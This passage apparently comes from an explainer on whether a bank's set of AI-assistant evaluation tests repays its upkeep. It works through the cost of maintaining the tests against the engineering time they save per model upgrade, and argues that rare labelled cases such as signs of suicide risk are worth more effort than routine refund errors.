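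Which view is right depends partly on how often the company changes its system. Suppose the bank has 1,000 tests and pays experts $90 an hour. Checking each test for six minutes a year costs $9,000, and writing 200 replacements at an hour each costs $18,000, for a total of $27,000. If the tests save two engineers two weeks each per model upgrade, at $100 an hour, each upgrade saves $16,000. Two upgrades a year would cover the upkeep, but one would not, unless the tests also prevented a costly failure.

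Some items also stay useful much longer than others. A comparison of two replies may lose much of its value when the next model arrives, whereas the bank can test any future assistant with the overdraft customer's request as long as the refund rule stands. But a rival could write a similar refund test in an afternoon, so that item gives the bank little advantage.

Rare cases are harder for a rival to copy. If one conversation in 5,000 contains a sign of suicide risk, a rival would need about 250,000 conversations to collect 50 examples, and clinicians to label them. The team maintaining the bank of labelled failures should spend most of its effort on cases like these, and stop collecting ordinary refund errors once it has enough recent ones.
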